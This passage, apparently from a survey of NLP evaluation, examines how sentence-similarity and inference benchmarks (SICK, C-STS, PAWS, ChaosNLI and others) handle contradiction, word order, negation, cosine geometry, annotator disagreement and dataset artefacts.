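Here simᵢ is the similarity in one respect, and wᵢ is the weight a rater gives it. One of their pairs matches a caption about a windsurfer skimming the water with one about a surfer riding a wave. The pair scores 5 out of 5 for "the base of the object", because both people stand on a board, and 1 for "the way the object is propelled", because one uses wind and the other a wave. If these were the only two respects, a rater who gave the board a weight of 0.75 would score the pair 4, and a rater who gave it 0.25 would score the pair 2, even if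 they agreed about every fact in the sentences.

### Contradictions that score as related

Each sentence pair in the SICK dataset has both an entailment label and a relatedness rating, and the dataset shows how far the two can diverge. *Comparative analysis of word embeddings in assessing semantic similarity of complex sentences* (2020) describes how SICK's designers made three new versions of each caption. One kept the meaning, one reversed it, and one rearranged the words to mean something else, as when "Two children are lying in the snow and are making snow angels" became "Two angels are making snow on the lying children".

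Ten people rated each pair for relatedness on a five-point scale. The points had no descriptions, unlike those of the STS scale, according to *Learning semantic sentence representations from visually grounded language without lexical knowledge* (2019). Raters saw only examples of related and unrelated pairs, so they had to decide how much a "not" should affect the score.

SICK's annotators did not treat contradiction as a reason for a low similarity score. *Determining Semantic Textual Similarity using Natural Deduction Proofs* (2017) reports that contradictions in SICK tend to score slightly above the average for all pairs, while neutral pairs range widely. This makes sense because two captions can hardly contradict each other unless they describe the same kind of scene, whereas neutral pairs include captions with nothing in common. The paper's default relatedness scores are 5 for entailment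 and 3 for both contradiction and neutral.

A model that recognised every contradiction and scored it near the bottom of the scale would therefore lose points on SICK relatedness. The competition that introduced most researchers to the dataset avoided this problem by scoring relatedness and entailment separately, as Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues (2014) explain in *SemEval-2014 Task 1*. A system that makes decisions from a single cosine uses one number for both.

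### Similarity in a stated respect

Deshpande and colleagues proposed to remove the ambiguity by telling both the rater and the model which aspect of the sentences to compare. In conditional semantic textual similarity (C-STS), each item has two sentences, a condition and a score from 1 to 5. The condition is a short phrase such as "the number of people".

"C-STS: Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity" built its dataset by pairing captions of photographs that an image model placed close together. It dropped pairs that shared too many words or had a low SimCSE cosine, which left sentences whose overall similarity was debatable. A crowd worker then wrote two conditions for each pair, one under which the sentences are similar and one under which they are not, and other workers scored the similarity under each condition. The dataset has 18,908 items.

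The table gives Spearman correlations with human scores, multiplied by 100. DiffCSE, which is related to SimCSE, learns from unlabelled sentences. The first two columns are for bi-encoders with no further training, and the last two are for models fine-tuned on C-STS.

| Model | STS Benchmark | C-STS | C-STS, fine-tuned bi-encoder | C-STS, fine-tuned cross-encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCSE, large | 88.1 | 1.9 | 47.5 | 43.2 |
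| SimCSE, base | 85.1 | 1.7 | 44.8 | 38.6 |
| DiffCSE, base | 84.4 | 0.9 | 43.4 | 38.8 |
| RoBERTa, large | 7.3 | −1.8 | 27.4 | 40.7 |

The scores near zero in the second column show that these encoders made almost no use of the condition, even though it was part of their input. Nearly every sentence pair appears twice, once with a condition that makes the sentences similar and once with a condition that makes them dissimilar. A model that ignores the condition gives both items about the same cosine, so its correlation will be close to zero however well it understands the sentences.

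LLMs did no better at the time. GPT-4 reached 43.6 with a short instruction and four worked examples, but only 21.0 without either. GPT-3.5 never scored above 17.

Part of the difficulty was in the labels. *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity* (2024) re-annotated the 2,834 validation items and looked for errors by having a model answer each condition as a question about each sentence. If the condition is "type of dish" and the answers are "sandwich" and "pizza", the similarity score should be low. *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement* (2025) used an LLM to rewrite the conditions and rescore the training items. In a manual check of 300 items, most of the new scores were accurate.

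On a cleaned version of the data, *PoLi-RL* (2025) reports a correlation of 76.1 for a model trained with reinforcement learning. The new method explains only part of the rise from 47.5, since ordinary fine-tuning came within four points of it on the same data. Cleaner labels and a different base model probably explain most of the improvement.

### The same words in another order

A simple test of a similarity model is to change only the order of the words in a sentence. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" share a topic and every word, but they mean different things. In Quora Question Pairs, only about 1,000 of the 400,000 pairs have identical words in a different order, and 80% of those are paraphrases, so training on it encourages a model to treat sentences with the same words as having the same meaning.

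Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, generated pairs for which that assumption fails. Their program swapped words or phrases of the same type within a sentence, such as two place names, and kept the result only if a language model scored it nearly as natural as the original. Most swaps change the meaning, so the researchers also paraphrased sentences from Wikipedia by translating them into German and back. Five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept the pairs on which at least four agreed. Some swaps were debatable. For example, raters split three to two on whether asking why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music is the same as asking why 21st-century music is so different from 20th-century music.

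The table shows accuracy (%) on Quora's ordinary test pairs and on the rearranged Quora pairs in PAWS. The last column is for models that also trained on about 12,000 PAWS pairs. BOW is a bag-of-words model, which counts words and two-word sequences. BOW and the BiLSTM are bi-encoders.

| Model | Quora | PAWS, trained on Quora | PAWS, trained on Quora and PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOW | 83.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 |
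| BiLSTM | 86.3 | 34.8 | 57.6 |
| ESIM | 85.3 | 38.9 | 66.5 |
| DecAtt | 87.8 | 33.3 | 67.4 |
| DIIN | 89.2 | 32.8 | 83.8 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 33.5 | 85.0 |

About 31% of these PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so a program that always answers "paraphrase" would score 31%. BERT's 33.5% is about what a model would score if it almost always gave that answer. Always answering "not a paraphrase" would score 69%, which is more than ESIM or DecAtt scored after the extra training (last column). Only DIIN and BERT clearly learned to use word order. BERT's accuracy on ordinary Quora pairs stayed at 90.5% after that training.

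The skill partly carries over to new text. Zhang and colleagues tested DIIN on the Wikipedia pairs, using the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 100 on this measure, and a random one scores about 44, the percentage of these pairs that are paraphrases. DIIN scored 46.0 after training on Quora alone, 70.5 after adding the rearranged Quora pairs, and 92.9 after adding rearranged Wikipedia pairs instead. But the same program made the swaps in both sets, so these scores are only weak evidence of how DIIN would handle other ways word order can change a meaning.

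### Reversals and restatements

The two sentences in every PAWS pair share most of their words. Testing whether a score depends on wording or meaning also requires pairs that mean the same thing in different words. Frias (2026) compared both kinds of pair in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, which examines software that accepts or rejects a text by its cosine similarity to another, for example to check that a rewritten instruction still means the same thing.

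People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it by replacing nearly every word. Frias measured overlap as the number of distinct words in both texts divided by the number in either. In his naturally written examples, overlap averaged about 0.72 between an instruction and its reversal and 0.06 between an instruction and its restatement. He computed embeddings for 20 instructions with nine configurations of seven encoders. In all 180 comparisons, the restatement moved the embedding farther than the reversal did, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3.

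Taken alone, this looks like proof that embeddings can't represent negation. But the two groups differ in wording as well as meaning, and the comparison can't separate the effects. Frias therefore built a set with four variants of each instruction. Here is an invented example for "Back up the server before installing the update":

| | Few words changed | Most words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Same instruction | "Back up the server before applying the update" | "Copy everything on the machine first, then patch it" |
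| Reversed instruction | "Never back up the server before installing the update" | "Patch the machine without copying anything" |

Suppose an encoder gives the two faithful variants cosines of 0.95 and 0.60, and the two reversals 0.93 and 0.55. The faithful variant scores higher in each column, so the encoder's scores reflect the reversal in both cases. The natural comparison, however, is between the reversal in the left column (0.93) and the faithful variant in the right (0.60), which makes the same encoder seem to score reversals higher.

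The real encoders behaved partly like this one. Frias used the AUC, which here is the chance that a faithful variant scores higher than a reversed one. In the natural comparison, the AUC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 cases (nine configurations on two tasks) and at most 0.04 in the rest. With overlap matched, the AUC ranged from 0.44 to 0.82, and the reversal moved the embedding more than the restatement did in 29 of 36 comparisons (one for each configuration, task and level of overlap).

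The best two encoders, bge and mxbai, separated high-overlap reversals from high-overlap paraphrases with AUCs between 0.79 and 0.90, which contradicts the general claim that embeddings cannot represent negation. The results don't show that embeddings represent it in general either, since the encoder in the working system that Frias examined stayed around chance, at 0.54 and 0.44. The evidence is also thin, because each cell has only ten pairs per task, all written by a single language model and labelled by one annotator. The 36 comparisons reuse the same instructions and closely related encoders, so 29 of 36 is weaker evidence than 29 independent results would be.

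Wording still had the larger effect. Every configuration distinguished high-overlap from low-overlap variants almost perfectly, with AUCs of at least 0.975, although Frias had deliberately set the two levels far apart. A single threshold therefore cannot separate faithful from reversed variants, even for an encoder that registers reversals. In the invented example, a threshold of 0.94 rejects both reversals but also the restatement, and one of 0.58 accepts both faithful variants but also the reversal at 0.93. Either way, the average of the accuracies on faithful and reversed variants is 75%, although the encoder ranks every matched pair correctly. At five thresholds that existing software or vendors use, no real configuration exceeded 70%, and the median was 52.5%.

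The working system did even worse. It was meant to flag any rewritten instruction whose cosine with the original was below 0.60, but it missed all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One replaced "Withhold the study drug" with "Administer the study drug" for participants who reported chest tightness, and scored 0.96. Part of the problem was that the threshold was too low, since every altered instruction scored at least 0.83. But even when Frias searched for a better threshold on the test data itself, none gave a balanced accuracy above 58%.

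He also tried to repair the check by making it account for word overlap. The repaired check scored 0.75 on one set of instructions and 0.53, close to guessing, on a set from a separate writing session. An NLI cross-encoder used instead of the cosine scored 0.83 on the first set and 0.53 on the second. In the second set, some faithful rewrites kept most of the original words and others almost none, so the relation between overlap and meaning that the repair had learned no longer held. The second set has only 40 rewrites, and the interval around the NLI result runs from 0.36 to 0.71, so a modest benefit is still possible.

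### Which words move the score

Nouns seem to have a large influence on similarity scores. In the word-removal study by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, deleting nouns cut RoBERTa's correlation on the STS Benchmark far more than shuffling all the words did. The PAWS results suggest that who does what to whom has little effect on the score unless the training data includes examples where it matters.

Frias's working system gives some evidence about smaller words. It did worst on changed quantities (AUCs of 0.16 and 0.07 on the two sets) and on obligations weakened from "must" to "should" (0.00 and 0.13), compared with about 0.44 on negation. An AUC of 0 means that every weakened instruction scored closer to its original than every faithful rewrite did. The low figures may reflect the size of the edit rather than any special insensitivity to "must", because swapping "must" for "should" changes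 one word, while the faithful rewrites changed many. Testing this would require the matched design, with separate sets for each class of word.

### Training embeddings on negation

If an encoder learned from its training to ignore "not", different training might teach it to take account of the word. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write four negated and two hedged versions of each of about 31,000 sentences. The negations went beyond adding "not"; for a sentence about a plane flying in the clouds, one was "The yellow plane is grounded". Hedged versions added phrases such as "reportedly". They then continued training MPNet, a popular similarity encoder, on these sentences. The loss, much like SimCSE's, pulled each sentence towards its hedged versions and pushed it away from its negated ones.

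Before this training, "Global warming is real" had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" and 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real". The training lowered the first score to 0.39 and raised the second to 0.85. The table shows the effect on larger tests.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| NevIR: ranking two documents for two queries that differ in a negation | 8.1 | 40.6 |
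| ExcluIR: queries that exclude something | 69.3 | 73.1 |
| Cannot: correlation with human scores on pairs with negation | 34.9 | 55.7 |
| M3-Counterfactual: ordering hedged, unsupported and negated medical claims | 16.2 | 47.3 |
| MTEB similarity tasks | 80.3 | 77.5 |
| MTEB retrieval tasks | 43.1 | 35.8 |

The score of 8.1 on NevIR is far below the 25 expected from guessing. A model gets credit only if it ranks the two documents correctly for both queries, and the correct order for one query is the reverse of the correct order for the other. An encoder that ignores the negation ranks the documents the same way for both queries and gets no credit, so a very low score suggests that the model consistently ignores negation rather than ranking at random. Even after training, the model got most of these pairs wrong. The LLM Llama-3-8B, which reads the query and both documents together, scored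 74.0 without any special training.

The gains came with losses elsewhere, mostly in retrieval. On a smaller group of general tests, Truong and colleagues found that training with the new negated sentences but without the hedged ones lowered the retrieval score from 48.5 to 30.9, while training with only the hedged ones left it at 48.8. Some of the loss may come from conflicting definitions of similarity. A page that contradicts a claim is still relevant to someone searching for that claim, and human raters give many contradictory pairs a middling similarity score. An encoder trained to push contradictions apart will therefore do worse both at retrieval and at matching human ratings.

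How to treat hedging is also a choice. Truong and colleagues count "I will probably go to school" as close to "I will go to school". That is reasonable for search, but in Frias's tests a rewrite that weakens an instruction is an error the check should catch. Frias mentions Truong and colleagues' data as a possible basis for a better check, but training that pulls hedged sentences closer to their unhedged versions could make weakened instructions harder to detect.

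### How rescaling changes a cosine

Part of a cosine similarity may reflect neither wording nor meaning. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved that cosines can be arbitrary in one family of linear models, of the kind used to recommend films. Let X be a table of which users watched which films. The model learns two matrices, A and B, such that XABᵀ is close to X. The rows of XA are the user vectors and the rows of B are the film vectors. The dot product of a user vector and a film vector predicts whether the user will watch the film.

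One common training objective minimises

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

where the second term discourages large values to prevent overfitting. A and B appear only as the product ABᵀ. Now take any diagonal matrix D with no zeros on its diagonal, multiply B by D and multiply A by its inverse. This stretches or shrinks each axis of the item vectors and does the opposite to the user vectors. The product becomes

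(AD⁻¹)(BD)ᵀ = AD⁻¹DBᵀ = ABᵀ

so every prediction, and the value of the objective, stays the same. The cosine between two items does not, because it depends on their lengths and angle after the stretching.

If two items have vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0) and a user has vector (2, 3), the items' dot products with the user are 5 and 2, and the cosine between the items is 1/√2, or 0.71. Stretching the items' first axis tenfold, to (10, 1) and (10, 0), and shrinking the user's to match, to (0.2, 3), leaves the dot products unchanged but raises the cosine to 100/(10√101), or 0.995. Shrinking the items' first axis tenfold instead, and stretching the user's to match, lowers the cosine to 0.10. All three versions fit the training data equally well. Steck and colleagues work out an extreme case in which the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, and one choice of the rescaling D makes the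 cosine between any two different items exactly 0.

A second common objective replaces the last term with λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²), which penalises the user and item vectors separately. In the example, the squared entries of the three vectors add up to 16 before the tenfold stretch and about 210 after it, so the two versions would no longer have the same training loss. This objective makes the cosines unique, though Steck and colleagues point out that unique cosines need not be the best measure of similarity.

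The proof doesn't carry over directly to an encoder such as SimCSE, whose training loss is computed from cosines. Stretching an axis would change those cosines and therefore the loss, so training fixes the scale. Steck and colleagues suggest training on cosine as one remedy. Sentence-BERT's original training on NLI labels is a less clear case, because it trains a classifier on top of the embeddings. Stretching an axis would change the cosines, but smaller classifier weights for that axis could keep the predicted labels the same. In practice, Sentence-BERT starts from a pretrained network and its cosines agree fairly well with human scores, so this freedom has not made them meaningless. Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, but their experiments cover only linear models and simulated users.

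### Information that a cosine misses

Even where training determines the cosines between embeddings, they may not reveal what an embedding contains. In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) used four pretrained models (BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and Electra) to turn each sentence into a vector in three ways: averaging the vectors of its tokens, taking the vector of a special token that stands for the whole input, and taking the vector of one random token. Since the average and the special token's vector represent the same sentence, one would expect them to be close.

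The cosine similarity between the two vectors was a poor guide to whether classifiers trained on them would perform similarly. In DeBERTa and Electra, the vectors were almost at right angles, with cosines near 0, yet classifiers trained on either one did about equally well on a benchmark of 216 language tasks. In RoBERTa, the vectors were close together, but the classifiers performed very differently.

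To check whether the two vectors held different but equally useful information, Nastase and Merlo trained a small network to recognise the sequence of phrases in a sentence from one kind of vector and tested it on the others. It still worked for BERT and Electra, so the vectors seem to encode sentence structure in the same way despite the large angle between them.

Cosine similarity doesn't determine whether a classifier can distinguish two vectors. The vectors (10, 0, 1) and (0, 10, 1) have a cosine of about 0.01, but a classifier that reads only the third number gives both the same output. A classifier that reads the second number can perfectly separate (10, 1) from (10, −1), even though their cosine is 0.98. If that second number recorded whether a sentence was negated, the embedding would represent negation without error, but a cosine threshold would almost never separate a sentence from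 its negation.

Nastase and Merlo did not test encoders fine-tuned for similarity, and they compared different vectors for the same sentence rather than vectors for different sentences. Their results therefore do not show that cosines from SimCSE or bge are uninformative. They do give a reason to train a classifier on pairs of embeddings before concluding, from a high cosine between a sentence and its negation, that an encoder has lost the negation.

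## How far people agree on the labels

A model's answer counts as an error when it differs from the gold label, but some pairs have no label that nearly everyone would choose. In one SNLI pair, the premise is that a person is gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute attached, and the hypothesis is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute". Of 100 people, 50 chose entailment and 50 chose neutral. People could choose entailment because a parachute brings people down safely, or neutral because the person may be gliding for fun and in no danger. SNLI's gold label is entailment, so a model that answers "neutral" is marked wrong even though half of the people gave the same answer. If a new test contains many such pairs, a low score may reflect disagreement among people rather than a failure to generalise.

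### One group of raters or two

Annotators may disagree because some are careless or because they understand the sentences differently. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tried to distinguish these causes in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*. They took 100 pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI and MNLI, and had 50 crowd workers rate each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After removing unreliable workers and adjusting for how each person used the slider, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

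If disagreement is only noise around one true answer, the ratings for a pair should form a single bell curve. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted both a single curve and a mixture of several curves to most of each pair's ratings, then checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. Most pairs had a single centre, but for 20% of pairs the mixture included a second curve with more than a fifth of the weight. Raters were split, for example, over whether swatting something is necessarily forceful.

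Raters disagreed more when they had more context. In a second experiment, the variance of their ratings was 0.34 for two words alone, 0.41 for two sentences containing them, and 0.56 for a sentence after a full paragraph. Longer texts are more tiring to judge, which may explain some of the increase. But the evidence that ratings fell into separate groups was also stronger with sentences and paragraphs than with single words, and tiredness alone would be more likely to scatter the ratings than to split them in two.

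Seeing the captioned photos did not resolve people's disagreements either. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, took 225 SNLI pairs with the gold label neutral and had the same five people judge each hypothesis first against the caption and later against the photo. Disagreement was lower with the photo for 63 pairs and higher for 85. People were also fairly sure of their answers when they disagreed. In the caption task, their confidence on a six-point scale averaged 5.4 for unanimous pairs and 4.7 for pairs that split three to two.

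### A hundred labels for each pair

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, introduced ChaosNLI, which has 100 new labels for each of 1,514 SNLI pairs and 1,599 MNLI pairs. They chose pairs where only three of the five original annotators had agreed on the gold label. To keep out careless workers, they mixed in pairs with an obvious answer and blocked anyone who got more than a quarter of these wrong.

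The new majority label differed from the old one for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. Five annotators are too few to find the majority view reliably on a disputed pair. If 60% of people would choose neutral and 40% entailment, the probability that at least three of five annotators choose neutral is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

so nearly a third of such pairs would get the less popular label. Other old labels were further off. Three of five annotators had decided that a woman wearing headphones on a bench is listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose neutral.

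To estimate the highest score a model could reach, Nie and colleagues had another group of 100 people label 200 pairs from each set and took their majority vote as an answer. The table compares this vote's accuracy (%) with that of two models fine-tuned on SNLI and MNLI.

| | SNLI pairs, old / new labels | MNLI pairs, old / new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 44.7 / 53.7 | 45.1 / 46.3 |
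| BERT-Base | 70.1 / 72.9 | 59.9 / 55.9 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 74.9 / 78.7 | 67.4 / 63.5 |
| Second group of people | 77.5 / 94.0 | 66.0 / 86.0 |

RoBERTa scored about as well as the second group on the old labels, so those labels leave little room to measure improvement on these pairs. On the new labels, it scored 15 points below the group on SNLI and 22 points below on MNLI. Disagreement among people can explain why the human vote reached only 86% on MNLI, but not why RoBERTa scored so far below that.

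Accuracy fell from about 90% on the ChaosNLI pairs with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least. Nie and colleagues conclude that most of the errors leading models share are on disputed pairs. A rough calculation supports this for MNLI. RoBERTa got about 520 of the 1,599 ChaosNLI pairs wrong. In the original ANLI experiments, a RoBERTa trained on the same two datasets scored 90.8% on MNLI's full matched development set, or about 900 errors in 9,815 pairs. If the two models behave alike, nearly 60% of the errors come from the 16% of pairs that are in ChaosNLI. The other 380 or so errors are on pairs where the original annotators mostly agreed.

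### Separating mistakes from legitimate variation

Vote counts don't show whether annotators in the minority had a good reason for their label, so *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) asked for reasons. Four annotators, three of them Master's students in computational linguistics, labelled 500 MNLI pairs from ChaosNLI. They could give a pair more than one label but had to write a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each reason made sense.

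In one pair, the premise is that newspapers might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece for preprints (advertising inserts), and the hypothesis is "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5". The annotators gave all three labels:

| Label | Reason | Judgement in the second round |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | The price is 5 dollars for a piece of newspaper | All four rejected it, including its writer |
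| Neutral | The premise gives the lowest price, not the highest | All four accepted it |
| Contradiction | The price is 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | Its writer rejected it, but two others accepted it |

Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if none of the annotators who chose it still accept their own reason for it. Under this rule, both entailment and contradiction are errors in this example, although two people still found the case for contradiction reasonable. The rule may overcount errors, because an annotator may withdraw a defensible label after reading a more persuasive reason for another one.

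Across the 500 pairs, 129 of the 878 distinct labels (about 15%) were errors by this rule. The rate for MNLI as a whole is probably lower, because these pairs were chosen for their disagreement. Removing the errors leaves an average of 1.5 labels per pair, so some pairs still have more than one label. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the same two rounds of judgements to separate the difficulty of a pair from lasting differences between annotators.

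### Comparing probabilities with human votes

Accuracy gives a model no credit for recognising that a pair is disputed. Researchers can instead compare the probabilities that a model gives to the three labels with the shares of people who chose them. Nie and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon distance. If p is the human distribution, q is the model's and m is the average of the two, the distance is

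JSD(p, q) = √( ½ Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/mᵢ) )

The distance between two label distributions is 0 when they are identical and grows as they differ more. In one MNLI example, the premise is "you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit" and the hypothesis is "Annexing Cuba is a great idea". Of 100 people, 69 chose contradiction, presumably because they took the premise as an argument against annexation, and 31 chose neutral, perhaps because an unpopular idea can still be a good one.

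Suppose model A gives contradiction a probability of 0.99 and neutral 0.01. The averages are then 0.84 and 0.16, the two sums are about 0.069 and 0.135, and the distance is √0.102, or 0.32. Model B gives contradiction 0.45 and neutral 0.55, for a distance of 0.17. Model A is marked correct because it picks the majority label, but model B's probabilities are closer to the spread of people's labels.

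None of the models that Nie and colleagues tested came close to matching the distribution of people's labels. On the SNLI pairs, the models' average distances from that distribution were between 0.22 and 0.24, compared with 0.06 between the two groups of people. On the MNLI pairs, they were between 0.31 and 0.32, slightly worse than giving every label the same probability (0.30). Larger versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet were more accurate than smaller ones but no closer to the human distribution on MNLI.

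Madaan and colleagues found the opposite effect of size. Among their six Llama and Mistral models, the larger ones were closer to the human distributions. This may be because they tested base models with a few examples in the prompt, whereas the earlier models had been fine-tuned on hundreds of thousands of examples with one label each. Even the best models were much further from people than two groups of people were from each other. The gap may be larger than it appears, because Madaan and colleagues report a divergence, which usually means the value before taking the square root, but their human figure comes from Nie and colleagues, who took the root.

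Larger models do not match human annotations better on every task. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, found that larger LLMs were more confident than smaller ones and further from human annotations. Moderation depends more on personal values than NLI does, so this finding need not conflict with the NLI result.

Madaan and colleagues also asked whether NLI benchmarks can still distinguish between models. As on ANLI, larger models in each family clearly beat smaller ones on SNLI, MNLI and HANS. The main exception was αNLI, in which a model chooses the more likely explanation of two events. Llama's 70-billion-parameter version scored about as well on it as the 405-billion one. Better labels can make differences between models clearer. On ChaosNLI's MNLI pairs, Llama 3.1 405B led Mixtral 8x7B by 10 points with the old labels (64.0% to 54.0%) and by 18 with the new ones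 (69.7% to 51.5%).

The uncertainty of newer open models is still a poor guide to which pairs people find doubtful. Riedler and colleagues tested 13 models that accept both text and images, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. On the caption version of their pairs, the models matched the new majority label 70% to 91% of the time. These accuracies are hard to interpret because most of the pairs were still neutral, so a model that always answered "neutral" would also have done well. The correlation between a model's uncertainty and that of the annotators is more informative, and its median was only 0.24. However, five annotators per pair give only a rough measure of human uncertainty, which would lower the correlation. The results also may not apply to much larger models or those that reason at length. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that long reasoning tends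 to produce confident conclusions, which is useful when there is one right answer but may not be when people disagree.

### Averages that hide two groups of raters

Similarity datasets usually publish only the average rating, so a score of 3 could mean that everyone chose 3 or that half chose 2 and half chose 4. In *Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity*, Wang, Tao and colleagues (2023) collected new ratings from 15 researchers for some pairs in the STS Benchmark. The pair "Someone is grating a carrot" and "A woman is grating an orange food" has a gold score of 2.5, but the new ratings ranged from 0.5 to 4.5 and were better described as two clusters than as one. Raters who assume the orange food is a carrot will see nearly the same event, while others may see two different foods.

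To find out how common this is, Wang and colleagues built a dataset of about 15,000 Chinese sentence pairs, including many they expected to be contentious. Four people rated each pair, and another 15 rated the 6,051 pairs on which the first four differed most. The researchers applied the same kind of test as Pavlick and Kwiatkowski to 2,000 of these contentious pairs and found a substantial second group in 11.3%. For most of the rest, ratings varied widely around one centre, so the average fairly represented the typical opinion but didn't show how much people differed.

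Models trained on average ratings did not learn to predict this variation. Wang and colleagues compared the uncertainty of two BERT-based models with the spread of human ratings on the contentious pairs and found correlations of 0.24 and −0.05. A model can therefore rank pairs well by their average score without indicating which pairs people disagree on.

### When datasets follow different guidelines

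Labelling rules can also differ between datasets, as they do between SNLI and SICK. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski gave raters the same instructions for all five of their sources, so their ratings can show how far the original labels depended on the original guidelines. They divided the slider into ranges for the labels and compared the new majority label with each dataset's own. They also fine-tuned a separate BERT on each dataset. The table shows percentage agreement.

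| Source | New majority and original label | BERT and original label | BERT and new majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 79.0 | 89.0 | 83.0 |
| MNLI | 70.7 | 81.8 | 68.7 |
| RTE2 (second PASCAL set) | 69.0 | 46.0 | 47.0 |
| DNC (mostly template-based) | 78.0 | 90.0 | 80.0 |
| JOCI | 65.1 | 69.8 | 58.1 |

On every source except RTE2, BERT reproduced the original labels more often than the new raters did. It had apparently learned something specific to each dataset, perhaps the labelling convention, the annotation artefacts or both. A model trained on other data would lack that knowledge, so it could understand every sentence and still score lower. If it gave the MNLI pairs the same labels as the new raters, it would score about 71%, 11 points below the BERT trained on MNLI.

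That figure is only a rough guide to how much of a transfer loss comes from labelling, because each sample had at most 100 pairs and the cut-offs on the slider were somewhat arbitrary. The pairs also came from training sets, where most SNLI and MNLI labels are a single writer's choice. Scores used for similarity also differ in what they measure. Wang and colleagues point out that SICK's raters judged relatedness, while those for another dataset, UNLI, estimated how likely the hypothesis was to be true. Rescaling either score to run from 0 to 5 does not make it a measure of equivalence in meaning.

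### Errors on pairs that people agree about

Models make some errors on pairs that people label almost unanimously, so disagreement among raters can't explain those errors. All 15 raters gave "Kenya Supreme Court upholds election result" and the same sentence with "SC" for "Supreme Court" between 4.5 and 5, but a BERT model fine-tuned on the STS Benchmark gave the pair 3.5. Even when raters disagree, a model's score can fall outside their range. Raters scored the pair about the man, the dog and the canoe anywhere from 0 to 3.5, but BERT gave it 4.3. BERT's 0.6 for the grated carrot pair was far from the average rating but within the raters' range. People also make some mistakes on HANS, but too few to account for BERT's score of 0% on pairs that only swap who mentioned whom.

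Researchers can therefore learn more from a transfer test by reporting accuracy separately for pairs with high annotator agreement. If a model's accuracy drops on those pairs too, disagreement is not the cause. Differences in guidelines could still be the cause, because people who follow the same instructions can all agree on a label that other instructions would rule out, as with the two sinking boats.

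## Why training produces shortcuts

When a model makes errors on sentence pairs that people agree about, the cause may be its training data, how it learned from that data, or both.

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature, such as one word, changes the probabilities of the labels. Given any one word, each label has a probability of 1/2 in a task with two labels and 1/3 in NLI, which has three. Their reason is that context can reverse what any word suggests. "Amazing" usually appears in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader also understands "The only amazing thing was the ticket price". In this view, every correlation in the data between one word and a label is an artefact, even when the word's meaning seems to justify it.

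To find such words, Gardner and colleagues calculate

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where n is how often the word occurs, p is the share of those uses under a given label, and p₀ is the share expected without an artefact. Suppose half of a word's uses fall under one of three labels, so that p − p₀ is 1/2 − 1/3, or 0.167. If the word occurs 30 times, the denominator is 0.086 and z is about 1.9. If it occurs 1,000 times, the denominator is 0.015 and z is about 11.2. Without smoothing, PMI gives the word the same score in both cases.

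SNLI contains about 28,000 different words, and some of them would reach a z of 3 or 4 by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divided their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000, which puts the threshold at a z of about 5. A word that appears under one label half the time crosses this threshold after about 200 uses. Many more words crossed it than the lists based on PMI would suggest, including very common words with only a slight imbalance. "For" and "to" had the highest scores for neutral, perhaps because workers often made a hypothesis neutral by adding a purpose.

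### How small biases become detectable

Gardner and colleagues also model how an annotator's habits create such imbalances. In a task with two labels, the annotator draws examples from an unbiased pool. Whenever a certain word appears with the less expected label, the annotator discards the example with probability r and draws another. Of the word's uses, half start with each label, but only a share 1 − r of one half survives. The other label's share of the uses therefore becomes

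1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.1, this share is 52.6%, which nobody would notice in a small sample. z is about 0.5 for a word that occurs 100 times and 5.3 for one that occurs 10,000 times, which is above the threshold used for SNLI. Collecting more examples in the same way makes the bias easier to detect but does not reduce it. Adding annotators reduces the bias if their habits differ and cancel out, but it doesn't remove habits they share, and all of SNLI's workers read the same instructions.

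A high z means an imbalance is unlikely to be due to chance, but the imbalance may still be too small to matter. To see whether models pick up these imbalances, Gardner and colleagues gave an ALBERT model trained on SNLI a single word as one sentence and left the other sentence empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The model gave the label a higher average probability for the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For a RoBERTa model trained on RTE, which has about a hundredth as much data as SNLI, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points.

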